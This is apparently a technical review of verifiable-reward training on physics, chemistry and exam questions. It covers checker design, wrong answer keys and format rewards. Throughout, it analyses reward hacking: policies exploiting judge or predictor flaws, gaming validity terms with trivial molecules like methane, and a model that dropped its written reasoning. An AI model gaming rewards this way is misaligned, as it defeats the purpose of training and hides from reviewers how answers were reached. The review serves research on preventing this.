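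They made this choice after a trial with the larger, 235-billion-parameter P1 model. When the training reward included a model judge, responses became much longer and validation scores were worse than with the rules alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to write wordy or odd answers that the judge favoured, and that rewarding wrong answers does more damage than missing right ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is a pair of training curves, with no count of the wrong answers that the judge accepted. They advise making a model judge's precision high before using it to improve recall.

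Luo and colleagues also trained with rules only, to limit reward hacking (a policy raising its reward through a flaw in the checker). To choose problems, they had a model attempt each one 72 times and graded the attempts with the rules. If the rules could not recognise any correct form of a problem's answer, the problem would have a success rate of zero, just like one that was too hard or had a figure missing. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash review the problems with no successes, but it looked for faults in the question (mismatched images, missing quantities and unclear wording). A sound problem whose answer the rules could not recognise might still have gone into training, where it would never earn a reward.

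Training with rules alone still raised the larger model's average exam score across 13 physics olympiads, from 33.5 to 35.9 in P1 and from 33.9 to 39.3 in P1-VL, out of about 53 marks.

### Extra credit for good form

Physics solutions have features that a program can check without knowing the answer, such as units and conservation laws. It is tempting to reward these too, since a correct final answer may be rare. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, compared a plain correct-or-not reward with a five-part one, using an open 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and a set of 2,268 physics problems. The five-part reward adds these terms and limits the total to between −1 and 1:

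| Term | Value | What the program tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 or 1 | The letter matches, the number is within 1%, or the formula is equivalent |
| Format | 0 or 0.10 | The answer box is not empty |
| Dimensions | 0 or 0.15 | The solution contains units, and SymPy recognises all of them |
| Symbols | 0 or 0.20 | SymPy can read the top and bottom of at least one fraction |
| Conservation | 0 or −0.25 | The answer violates a stored energy or momentum balance by more than 5% |

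Some of these tests check much less than their names suggest. The dimensions term does not check that a force has the dimensions of a force, so a solution that gives a force in metres can still receive the 0.15. The symbols term would accept a fraction such as 1/2 anywhere in the working.

Yang gives an example with a reference answer of 19.6 N and eight rollouts, four of them right. The advantages below follow from the rewards in Yang's paper, although the paper prints slightly different ones:

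| Final answer | Working | Five-part reward | Advantage, five-part | Advantage, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four rollouts) | Varies | 1.00 | +0.96 | +1.00 |
| 42.0 | Units and a fraction | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.00 |
| 42.0 | A fraction but no units | 0.30 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| 19.8 | Units but no fraction | 0.25 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| None | Rambling | 0 | −1.59 | −1.00 |

The first answer of 42.0 is more than double the right value, yet it gets a reward of 0.45: 0.10 for the box, 0.15 for the units and 0.20 for the fraction. The answer of 19.8, a small arithmetic slip just outside the 1% tolerance, gets 0.25 and a much larger penalty. The four right rollouts gain nothing from good form because the reward is capped at 1. The extra terms therefore mainly affect how the wrong answers rank against each other. In Yang's measurements, the five-part reward changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs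 of rollouts within groups, and both rollouts were wrong in 87% of those pairs.

The distortion is worse when the whole group is wrong. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, but seven receive 0.10 for a filled box and the eighth receives 0.45. After division by the standard deviation, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right answer among seven wrong ones under the plain reward. Yang reduced the number of all-wrong groups by removing problems that the policy never solved.

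The plain reward trained the better model on most tests. Yang compared the two after 60 training steps from the same random seed:

| Test | Before training | Plain reward | Five-part reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysOlym-A, olympiad problems | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysReason, multi-part problems | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
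| PhyX, 1,000 multiple-choice questions | 73.7% | 78.0% | 78.3% |

The comparison used one run of each reward, which is limited evidence. Yang repeated the plain-reward run with two more seeds. Across the three seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on PhysOlym-A and 1.5 on OlympiadBench, well below the gaps of 6.4 and 4.9 points between the two rewards. On PhysReason the standard deviation was 6.4 points, but the comparison used the plain reward's worst seed, so the gap of 8.9 points may be an underestimate. Yang did not repeat the five-part reward run or remove the reward's terms one at a time, so it is unclear which terms lowered the scores.

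The effect may fade in a longer run, because once every wrong rollout receives the same 0.45, each group contains only two reward values, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as the plain reward. A comparison at 60 steps cannot show whether the five-part model would then catch up.

The model also learned some formatting from the plain reward, without a separate format reward. Yang inspected 30 olympiad problems that the model solved only after training and found that one recurring fault before training was failing to commit to a boxed answer. The plain reward discourages this because an answer outside the box earns no reward.

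### The right number from the wrong physics

So far the reference answers have come from people. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) generated them with a physics simulator, MuJoCo. Their program assembles random scenes from parts such as blocks, pulleys and springs, simulates them and records quantities such as velocity and string tension. It then writes a question whose answer is a recorded value, such as the velocity of a block after three seconds.

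A simulated answer can be trusted only if the simulation matches the text of the question. If a block runs into a pulley, for example, the recorded motion no longer fits the description, so the program cuts off the recording where the acceleration suddenly jumps. Because the simulator approximates the motion in small time steps, the reward allows a relative error of 5%. For Yang's 19.6 N problem, that tolerance would accept anything from 18.62 to 20.58 N, including the mistaken answer of 19.8 N.

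Prabhudesai and colleagues were more concerned about what they call shortcut solutions, in which the policy simplifies the physics incorrectly but still gets the right number. In their example, a block slides on a movable wedge, and a weak model treats the two as a single body. If its result happens to match the reference answer, training reinforces the mistaken reasoning.

To find such questions, the program removes one part of the scene at a time, or glues moving parts together, and runs the simulation again. It discards the question if any simplified scene gives the same answer. This removed about 15% of the questions. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without the filter and tested it on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. The score was 5.68% before training, 7.14% after training on unfiltered questions and 13.15% after training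 on filtered ones. The test had only 77 problems, so the six-point gain from filtering amounts to between four and five problems.

The 5% tolerance can also create shortcuts. Suppose a horizontal force of 20 N pulls a 10 kg cart, and a 0.3 kg block rests on its frictionless top. The block stays behind as the cart moves, so the cart accelerates at 20/10 = 2 m/s². A solver who wrongly assumes that the block moves with the cart gets 20/10.3, or about 1.94 m/s². This is 2.9% too low, so a 5% tolerance accepts it and a 1% tolerance rejects it. To catch this case, the filter would have to treat two simulated answers as equal whenever they are within the reward's tolerance.

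The filter removes some questions that have valid shortcuts. For example, the floor pushes up on the cart with a force equal to the combined weight, about 101 N, whether or not the block is glued down, so treating the cart and block as one body is good physics. But the checker receives only the number, so it can't distinguish a solver who knows why the simplification is allowed from one who always makes it. Discarding such questions loses some sound training material, but it also reduces how often training rewards bad habits.

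Training on simulated questions also improved results on real exam questions. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on text-only mechanics questions from JEEBench, a collection of JEE Advanced problems, rose from 34.4% to 52.3%.

### Chemistry in exams

Most chemistry answers in entrance exams are numbers or option letters, and the usual rules for these apply. Compound names are harder to check. Propan-2-ol, 2-propanol and isopropyl alcohol are the same compound, but a string comparison treats them as different answers. A molecular formula is easier to compare but may not identify the compound, since C₂H₆O is the formula of both ethanol and dimethyl ether. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the answer is a letter.

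Research chemistry is different, because the answer is often the molecule itself, and many molecules may be acceptable.

### Reading a molecule

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Letters stand for atoms, and atoms written next to each other are bonded. Brackets enclose branches, and matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring. Hydrogen atoms are usually left out. Ethanol can be written as `CCO`, `OCC` or `C(O)C`, depending on the starting atom.

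A string comparison would therefore reject many right answers. A chemistry toolkit such as the open-source RDKit converts the text into a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and fills in the hydrogens. If the text opens a ring without closing it, or gives a carbon atom five bonds, the conversion fails and the answer is invalid. Otherwise the toolkit can write the graph in canonical SMILES, a standard spelling that doesn't depend on which atom the original text started from. Two answers match if their canonical SMILES are identical.

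The designer still has to decide what counts as the same molecule. The SMILES strings for the two mirror-image forms of the amino acid alanine differ only in having one @ sign or two. A checker that ignores these signs treats the two forms as equal. That may be fine in a question about molecular weight, but it could be a serious mistake in one about a drug.

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, used checks of this kind to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research organisation FutureHouse. It learned from 640,730 problems with a different test for each kind of task:

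| Task | When the checker accepts an answer |
|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | It is exactly the recorded molecule |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | The formula matches and the molecule is plausible |
| Add required functional groups | The formula and one to three specified groups are present, and the molecule is plausible |
| Identify a natural compound | It is at least 70% similar to the recorded molecule |
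| Change a molecule's solubility | A prediction model finds the required change, and the other constraints hold |
| Plan a one-step synthesis | Every ingredient is on sale, and a prediction model gives the target as the product |
| Choose a molecule by its smell, toxicity or other property | The option matches |

Several of these tasks have no single reference answer, so the checker tests whether the molecule has certain properties. It can wrongly accept an answer if the designer omitted a requirement.

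The similarity test for natural compounds deliberately accepts some molecules other than the recorded one, because the question doesn't contain enough information to determine the structure. The program lists the small atomic neighbourhoods found in each molecule and calculates the Tanimoto similarity:

$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where A and B are the two lists. If the molecules have 50 different neighbourhoods between them and share 35, the similarity is 0.7, just enough for full reward.

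### Checkers that predict

For solubility and synthesis, the checker relies on predictions by other trained models. Measuring whether an edited molecule dissolves better requires a laboratory, so the reward uses an estimate from a model called KDESol. A policy can earn this reward by improving solubility or by finding molecules for which KDESol is wrong.

The synthesis check uses the Molecular Transformer, a model that predicts the product of a reaction. Narayanan and colleagues tested the published version of this model on their own held-out reactions, and it predicted 64.1% of products correctly. ether0 reached 70% on the same test after seeing 46,000 training examples. When checking proposed syntheses, the Molecular Transformer may therefore have been less accurate at predicting products than the model it was scoring. Its error rate in training could differ from 36%, because the syntheses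 ether0 proposed were not a random sample of the test reactions. But the checker probably gave no reward to some sound syntheses and full reward to some unsound ones.

The program checks whether ingredients are for sale using a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a large catalogue. The filter never rejects a molecule that is in the catalogue, but it occasionally accepts one that isn't. The error recurs whenever the policy proposes that molecule, but similar molecules don't usually share it, so the policy has no general pattern to exploit. A prediction model's mistakes are easier to exploit because they often extend to whole families of similar molecules.

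When Narayanan and colleagues could not accurately calculate a property, they turned the task into a multiple-choice question whose answer came from an experiment. About 16,000 problems took this form, covering properties such as scent and passage into the brain. This keeps unreliable predictions out of the reward, but a model can again be rewarded for a lucky guess.

### Rewards for strange or merely valid molecules

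A molecule can satisfy a written requirement without being useful to a chemist. Benzene and prismane, an explosive cage of six carbon atoms, both have the formula C₆H₆, so a checker that only counts atoms would reward either one. For several tasks, ether0's checker therefore also splits the molecule into rings and local groups to judge whether a chemist could plausibly make it.

Narayanan and colleagues first trained seven specialist models, then trained a single model on their correct responses, and finally trained that model on all tasks by reinforcement learning. For some open-ended tasks, the responses contained molecules with undesirable substructures, so they removed these responses from the single model's training examples. The substructures reappeared during the final reinforcement learning because the reward function still gave credit for molecules that contained them. The researchers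 then added a bonus for molecule quality during the last steps of training.

ether0's basic reward offers nothing for format alone. It multiplies a format score of 0 or 1 by an accuracy score, so a neatly written wrong answer gets 0, unlike the answer of 42.0 in Yang's example. Only one specialist had partial credit, with 0.5 for a molecule that had the right formula but failed another requirement. In the final stage, accuracy was all or nothing.

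*LatentChem* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a reward with separate terms for format, validity and correctness. If these terms are added together, a well-formed wrong molecule gets a higher reward than unreadable text. This can help early in training, when right answers are rare and the policy still writes broken SMILES. But the policy could also get the validity reward on any question that asks for a molecule by answering `C`, the SMILES for methane. Once every rollout in a group is valid, the validity reward cancels out when the advantages are computed.

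None of the three terms covers the reasoning. The model can calculate with internal vectors before it writes anything, and earlier training had also taught it to write out its reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it stopped writing the reasoning in most tasks and gave its answer after little more than a full stop or a colon. Its answers did not get worse, and on a chemistry reasoning benchmark it won 59.88% of non-tied comparisons against a version that still reasoned in text. But without the written steps, a reader could not tell whether a correct molecule came from sound chemistry.

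## What if the answer key is wrong?

A checker can compare two answers correctly and still return the wrong reward, because it only tests whether the policy's answer matches the stored one. In the ellipse question, the correct answer is cot α = 3/4, but suppose someone entered tan α = 4/3 in the dataset by mistake. Of eight rollouts, three reach 3/4, one confuses the two functions and answers 4/3, and four give other wrong answers. The checker rewards only the 4/3. Under the original GRPO formula, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven, including the three correct ones, each get −0.38. The group contains one false positive and three false negatives, even though all eight comparisons were accurate.

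A wrong key causes a systematic error, since the error can recur whenever training returns to the question. The damage depends on whether the policy ever gives the answer in the key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key active if the policy can produce its answer and inactive if it can't. An active key trains the policy to make a particular mistake. An inactive key, such as a stored answer of 7,343 that no rollout would match, wastes only computing time.

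### Errors in official keys

Exam boards also make mistakes in their keys. After each session of JEE Main, the National Testing Agency publishes a provisional key, candidates send in objections with proof, and subject experts rule on them (Physics Wallah, 2026). The agency dropped nine questions from the January 2026 session after this review and 12 from the January 2025 session, according to NDTV's *JEE Main 2026 Final Answer Key Out* (2026). The 2025 session had ten papers of 75 questions each, so the 12 were 1.6% of the total. ThePrint's *NTA under fire once again after a record 12 questions dropped* (2025) compares that with a limit of 0.6%.

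A dropped question may be ambiguous or have no correct option, so these counts are not just counts of wrong keys. The agency gave no official reason for dropping nine questions in 2026, seven in physics and two in mathematics according to NDTV (2026). But an Indian parliamentary committee attributed the 2025 withdrawals to errors in the answer key, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *Parliamentary Panel Flags Major Issues In NTA Exams*.

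The agency also accepted more than one answer to four questions in January 2026, according to India TV's *JEE Main final answer key 2026* (2026). If a dataset stores only one of those answers, the checker will reject the other. Storing both can also cause errors, because a checker built for multiple-correct questions may require the policy to select both options.

Answer keys can change months after an exam. In NEET 2024, the testing agency gave full marks for either of two options in a physics question. More than 400,000 candidates had chosen the option that agreed with an old school textbook. In July 2024, after three experts from IIT Delhi examined the question, the Supreme Court ordered the agency to accept only the other option, and those candidates lost five marks each (Rediff, 2024). A dataset compiled that June and never updated would still have the old key.

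These errors are from national exams, where candidates have a strong reason to look for them. Practice questions usually get less scrutiny, so their error rate is probably higher. Audits of other training and test data have found much higher rates. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming test, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded steps from mathematical solutions.

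### How the Aryabhata 2 team checked its keys

When they first inspected PhysicsWallah's question banks, Rastogi and colleagues found that some keys were wrong or inconsistent. They don't say how many. Their pipeline first cleaned the questions and then tested the answers:

| Subject | Raw questions | After cleaning | After answer verification | Final curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 471,000 | 342,000 | 314,000 | 30,000 |
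| Chemistry | 527,000 | 375,000 | 345,000 | 30,000 |
| Mathematics | 534,000 | 419,000 | 385,000 | 30,000 |
| General reasoning | 247,000 | 230,000 | 210,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1.78 million | 1.36 million | 1.25 million | 100,000 |

Cleaning removed questions that contained images, since the model reads only text, and questions whose LaTeX would not compile. The language model Qwen3-30B then flagged questions that lacked the information needed to solve them, and another model filtered out questions from subjects that didn't belong. None of these steps checks the answer key, so a well-written question stored with the wrong letter passes them all.

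To test the keys, the team had GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model they were training, solve each question once. They used Qwen3-30B to check whether the final answer matched the key. About 80% of the questions passed. GPT-OSS-120B then made four more attempts at each remaining question, and the team accepted the question if any attempt matched the key, which added 8%. Sixteen more attempts at each question still left added another 4%. The team discarded the last 8%, about 110,000 questions.

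A question could therefore survive with one agreement in 21 attempts. This protects hard questions with sound keys, but it also gives a wrong key 21 chances to pass. If each attempt hits the wrong key with probability p, independently of the others, the key survives with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{21}$$

This calculation is not in the Aryabhata 2 paper. It gives the following survival rates:

| Chance of hitting the wrong key per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 5 attempts | After 21 attempts |
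|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 66% |
| 25% (a blind guess among four options) | 25% | 76% | 99.8% |

The value of p differs from question to question. A strong model that can solve the problem rarely picks the wrong option, so p is close to zero and the filter works well. p is high when the model is guessing, or when the key contains a mistake that the model also tends to make. Judge errors also raise p. If the judge wrongly reports a match in 1% of comparisons, p is at least about 1% even if the solver never gives the stored answer. Because p varies, the average survival rate is lower than the average p would suggest. If half of the wrong keys have p = 0 and the other half have p = 10%, the average p is 5%, but only about 45% of the wrong keys survive.

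An example shows where the surviving errors come in. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cleaned questions have a wrong key, each with p = 5%, and that the stages accept the shares that Rastogi and colleagues report:

| Stage | Questions | Expected wrong keys | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted after the first attempt | 800 | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| Accepted after four more | 80 | 8.8 | 11% |
| Accepted after sixteen more | 40 | 21.7 | 54% |
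| Discarded | 80 | 17.0 | 21% |

Under these assumptions, the last stage accepts more wrong keys than right ones, and the whole procedure reduces the share of wrong keys only from 5% to 3.6%. With p = 1%, about 7 of the 40 questions accepted last would have a wrong key. The true figures are unknown, but in both cases a late agreement is much weaker evidence that a key is right than an immediate one.

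An experiment on another model supports the same conclusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sampling the small model Qwen2.5-3B 64 times on each MATH-500 problem. The model's frequent answers were mostly right, and its rare answers were mostly wrong. A rare answer is more trustworthy if it matches the key, since most keys are right. But if 15 of 16 attempts give 12 and one gives the stored answer, 7, the key should be rechecked, although the Aryabhata 2 rule accepts it.

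### Wrong keys among the hardest questions

After verification, Rastogi and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty, using four more attempts at each. They called a question trivial if all four attempts matched the key, learnable if one to three did, and challenging if none did. They used these labels to decide when each question entered training.

A wrong key makes even an easy question look hard. If each attempt has a 5% chance of matching the wrong key, all four miss it 81% of the time, and the question counts as challenging even if the model solved it correctly every time. In the example above, about 27 of the 33 questions whose wrong keys survived would fall into this category. If a tenth of the questions with correct keys were also challenging, questions with wrong keys would make up 23% of the category, compared with 3.6% of all verified questions.

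The last phase of Aryabhata 2's training used about 15,000 challenging questions, with groups of 64 to 128 rollouts. Large groups make the policy more likely to find a rare correct solution, but also more likely to match a wrong answer key. If each rollout has a 1% chance of matching the wrong key, at least one of 128 will match it 72% of the time. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, a single matching rollout gets an advantage of +0.99, and the other 127 get about −0.01 each.

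The filter also discards sound questions that GPT-OSS-120B fails to solve. If the larger model has a 1% chance of solving a question in one attempt, the filter discards it 81% of the time. At 5% the figure is 34%, and at 20% it is below 1%. This probably does little harm to training, because the smaller policy would seldom solve the discarded questions either. But it limits the curriculum to questions that an existing model can answer at least occasionally. Wrong keys are also more likely to pass the filter when they match the larger model's mistakes.

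Verification removed between 8.0% and 8.7% of the cleaned questions in every subject. These rates are surprisingly similar, given that GPT-OSS-120B scored 96% on the mathematics questions of JEE Main 2025 but only 80% on the chemistry questions. Guessing may partly explain this, because a model with 21 attempts can eventually match the stored option on most multiple-choice questions, even if it can't solve them. The chemistry questions in the bank may also be easier.

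### Taking away the options

PhysicsWallah guarded against such guesses when training its earlier model. In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) started with about 250,000 JEE mathematics questions and removed the answer options, so the model had to give a number, for example, rather than choose from 6, 8, 12 and 16. They also removed questions that make no sense without options, such as those asking which of several statements is true, and questions that were based on diagrams, badly formatted or not in English. About 130,000 questions remained.

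Without options, a model can't pick one at random or work backwards by substituting each one into an equation. A blind guess has a small chance of success instead of 25%, although answers such as 0, 1 and 2 are still fairly easy to guess. If p falls from 25% to 1%, a wrong key's chance of surviving 21 attempts falls from 99.8% to 19%.

The defence is weaker when the answer key lists the wrong letter. Suppose the correct option is C, but the key lists B. When the options are removed, option B's value becomes the reference answer. Question writers often choose wrong options that result from common mistakes, so a model may reach that value by making one of those mistakes.

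Removing the answer options also rules out many questions that test concepts. Aryabhata 2 kept its multiple-choice, assertion-reasoning and matching questions, so GPT-OSS-120B can still guess when it checks an answer key, and the policy can still guess during training.

The first Aryabhata's team did not check its answer keys separately. They sampled four solutions to each question and found 31,470 questions, 24% of the total, where no solution matched the key. They reserved these for reinforcement learning, which had its own filter for questions that proved too hard. The reserved questions would have included most of those with inactive wrong keys, along with the hardest sound questions. Both can produce four failures, so the sampling couldn't distinguish them.

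### Training on a model's own mistakes

Earlier work suggested that wrong keys hardly matter. In one widely discussed experiment, a model trained entirely on answers marked as incorrect came within 5% of the accuracy achieved by training on correct answers, as measured on the MATH-500 test. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected the data behind that result. The keys were wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set.

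Zhu and Kang drew 20 of these supposedly wrong answers at random and found that eight were right. For some problems, the original key listed only one of several valid answers. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used math-verify to compare the stored answers with these lists, and had GPT-5 recheck those that still looked wrong. They checked 100 examples by hand, revised GPT-5's instructions when they found errors in its judgements, and repeated the process until a sample of 100 had none.

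Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems with wrong keys. If 16.4% were the true share of right answers, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more only about 1% of the time, so they may have missed some right answers. They therefore describe their figure as a minimum. GPT-5 Pro also found that the original key was incomplete for 9.0% of the problems. The share for DeepScaleR as a whole is probably lower, because the checker had marked a model wrong on all of these problems.

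The same Qwen model did much worse than before when trained on the purged data. Its accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC (the last two are American mathematics competitions). It did no better than a model rewarded simply for putting an answer in a box. The loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang also found measurable losses when 20% to 30% of the keys were wrong, and found no level at which wrong keys were harmless.

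The training reward did not reveal that the keys were wrong. It averaged 149% higher on the wrong keys than on the right ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. The model's responses also became shorter, and when allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training.

Using random numbers between 1 and 1,000 as keys did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This is harder to explain, since most such keys should be inactive. Perhaps the few accidental matches rewarded guessing, but Zhu and Kang did not test this.

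### How many wrong keys can training tolerate?

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found more tolerance for wrong keys. They replaced a share of the keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which makes a wrong key about as likely as possible to reward a wrong answer. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of the keys left test scores close to those from clean data. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when 70% of the keys were wrong, whereas Llama models did worse from 50%. In mathematics, the Llama models learned the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones.

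The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% could also look "close to clean" on a graph. And if some of the replacement answers were right, as in the dataset Zhu and Kang inspected, the true share of wrong keys was lower than stated.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems to test active and inactive keys separately. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The model's average before training was 24.8%.

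| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Active keys did more damage at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. The rise from 36.1% to 36.8% in the inactive column suggests that differences of about a point mean little.

These experiments suggest that if a few percent of Aryabhata 2's keys are wrong, average performance would drop only slightly. However, Rahman and colleagues replaced keys at random, while a filter like Aryabhata 2's would leave most of its wrong keys among the hardest questions, where the policy produces few correct answers to offset them.

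### Replacing wrong keys

Some training algorithms are designed to correct for errors in the reward without identifying which rewards are wrong. Zhu and Kang tested one such method on their mathematics data and gave it the true error rate, which a real project would have to estimate. With half of the keys wrong, neither this method nor four other modified algorithms did better overall than ordinary GRPO.

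Researchers compared this kind of algorithmic correction with repairing the labels by hand in a different task, turning plain English questions into database queries. They reviewed 600 training examples from BIRD, a public dataset, and corrected 372 of them (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it. Across five models, training on the hand-corrected examples gave 5.7 to 12.1 points higher accuracy than training on the originals. Models trained on the originals with the algorithmic correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the hand-corrected examples.

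The correction uses an average error rate and assumes that errors occur independently, but a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Knowing that 62% of the keys are wrong doesn't identify which ones, so the method adjusts the rewards for sound and faulty questions by the same rule. Correcting the wrong keys reverses the reward only on the faulty questions.

People can correct 600 examples by hand but not a million, so Yang and colleagues let the policy propose new keys during training. Their program records the policy's most common answer to each question. After the first few passes through the data, it replaces the key with that answer if the answer's share of the rollouts has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over the question's history. The method relies on the correct keys improving the policy enough that it starts to solve questions whose keys are wrong.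 With half of the keys wrong, the method raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive wrong keys and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. With 90% active wrong keys, accuracy reached only 25.1%, barely above that of the untrained model.

The same idea can fail when there are no trusted keys. In an experiment in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained only on its own majority answers improved at first, then deteriorated rapidly as training reinforced the wrong majority answers. Accuracy remained stable when the experimenters excluded the wrong labels, but this required knowing the right answers. *DE-Venus* (2026) adds a safeguard to Yang and colleagues' method by requiring the new answer to reach a minimum level of reliability and outperform the existing key by a set margin. A mistake that the policy makes consistently can still meet both conditions and replace a correct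 key.

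## What does a format-alignment phase do?

Even when the answer key is right, a rollout gets no reward if the checker can't find its answer. Format training therefore teaches the policy to put the answer where the checker can find it. It also helps readers, since a student who wants to know why the answer is B learns little from the letter alone. Rastogi and colleagues address both needs in a short phase at the start of training, which they call format alignment.

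### Why the first questions are easy

The phase lasts 300 training steps and uses about 5,000 questions, with groups of eight rollouts and a limit of 4,000 tokens per rollout. The batch size is 128. If this number counts rollouts, each step covers 16 questions and the phase covers 4,800, so each question appears about once.

The team took these questions from the trivial category, where all four test attempts had matched the key. With a plain reward of 0 or 1, such questions teach almost nothing, because all eight rollouts usually get the same reward. But Aryabhata 2's reward is a product:

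$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} \times R_{\text{format}}$$

If all eight answers are right and fully credited, every rollout has an accuracy reward of 1, and any difference in reward comes from layout. On a hard question, most rollouts have an accuracy reward of 0, so the product is 0 for those rollouts regardless of layout.

Easy questions also train the policy to answer with an option's letter. A response that gives the option's text instead earns half credit, which is below the group average when most responses give the letter.

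The team oversampled chemistry questions because GPT-OSS-20B had done much worse in chemistry during early experiments. The model is unlikely to learn new chemistry from questions it already solves, but they may help it learn to format chemical answers.

### A score based on character counts

In early experiments with the accuracy reward alone, the model often stopped at a correct answer as soon as it had finished reasoning, with too little explanation for a student. Rastogi and colleagues also wanted to prevent very long reasoning and loops. Their format reward uses only character counts. A program splits each response at the marker that closes the reasoning, then counts the characters in the final-answer segment (c_sol), which includes the explanation, and in the whole response (c_tot). With ρ = c_sol / c_tot, the reward is

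$$R_{\text{format}} = S_{\text{len}}(c_{\text{sol}}) \times S_{\text{ratio}}(\rho)$$

The length score, S_len, is 0 if the final segment has fewer than 100 characters. It rises to 0.6 at 100 characters, 0.8 at 250 and 1 at 500. The ratio score is

$$S_{\text{ratio}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\rho}{0.3},\ \frac{1-\rho}{0.3}\right)$$

This equals 1 when the final segment makes up 30% to 70% of the response, and it falls steadily towards 0 on either side.

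If the marker is missing, the format reward is 0.

Suppose a response has 6,000 characters, 1,200 of them in the final segment. The length score is 1. The ratio is 0.2, which gives a ratio score of 0.2/0.3, so the format reward is 0.67. A group of eight rollouts on an easy question might look like this:

| Rollouts | Answer | Final segment / whole response | Format reward | Total reward | Advantage |
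|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Right | 2,400 / 6,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.375 |
| Three | Right | 1,200 / 6,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.042 |
| One | Right | 80 / 4,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.625 |
| One | Wrong | 2,400 / 6,000 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.625 |

Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group average of 0.625. Six rollouts reach the right answer with an adequate explanation, but training favours the three with the better ratio. The wrong answer receives no reward despite its perfect layout, and neither does the right answer with an 80-character explanation.

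The average that each rollout is compared with also rises as the policy learns. If two of the three rollouts with a reward of 0.67 had reached 1, the average would be 0.708, and the remaining one would get an advantage of −0.042. Once all eight rollouts are correct and have full marks for layout, the question has no further effect.

### Adding or multiplying

Many designers add the layout score to the accuracy score. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a training recipe for models that reason about text and images, has the reward

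$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

Here R_fmt is 1 if the reasoning block is valid and exactly one answer box follows it, 0.5 if the block is valid but the number of boxes is wrong, and 0 if the block is invalid. The accuracy term counts only when R_fmt is 1. A response with the correct layout earns 0.1 even if its answer is wrong.

*CAS* (2026), a method for training models that search for information, also uses a sum. A wrong answer in fully valid form earns 0.2, and a right answer that breaks the format rules loses 0.2. The three schemes compare as follows:

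| Response | Aryabhata 2's product | Sum with 0.1 for layout | Sum with 0.2 for layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good layout | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, faulty layout | From 0 to just below 1 | 0 or 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, good layout | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, faulty layout | 0 | 0 or 0.05 | 0 or 0.1 |

The summed rewards have an advantage when the policy solves almost nothing, because they still separate well-formed responses from broken ones. The product gives every wrong response 0, so a group with only wrong responses has no effect on training. Aryabhata 2 can use the product because it starts with a capable model and questions that this model already solves.

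Adding a format reward to an accuracy reward is risky because layout is much easier to learn than mathematics. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes runs in which the format reward climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near 0, and recommends multiplying the two rewards instead. Giving the format reward a small weight offers little protection if the algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as Yang's five-part physics reward showed. Without that division, a single reward of 0.1 among seven zeros gives an advantage of only +0.0875.

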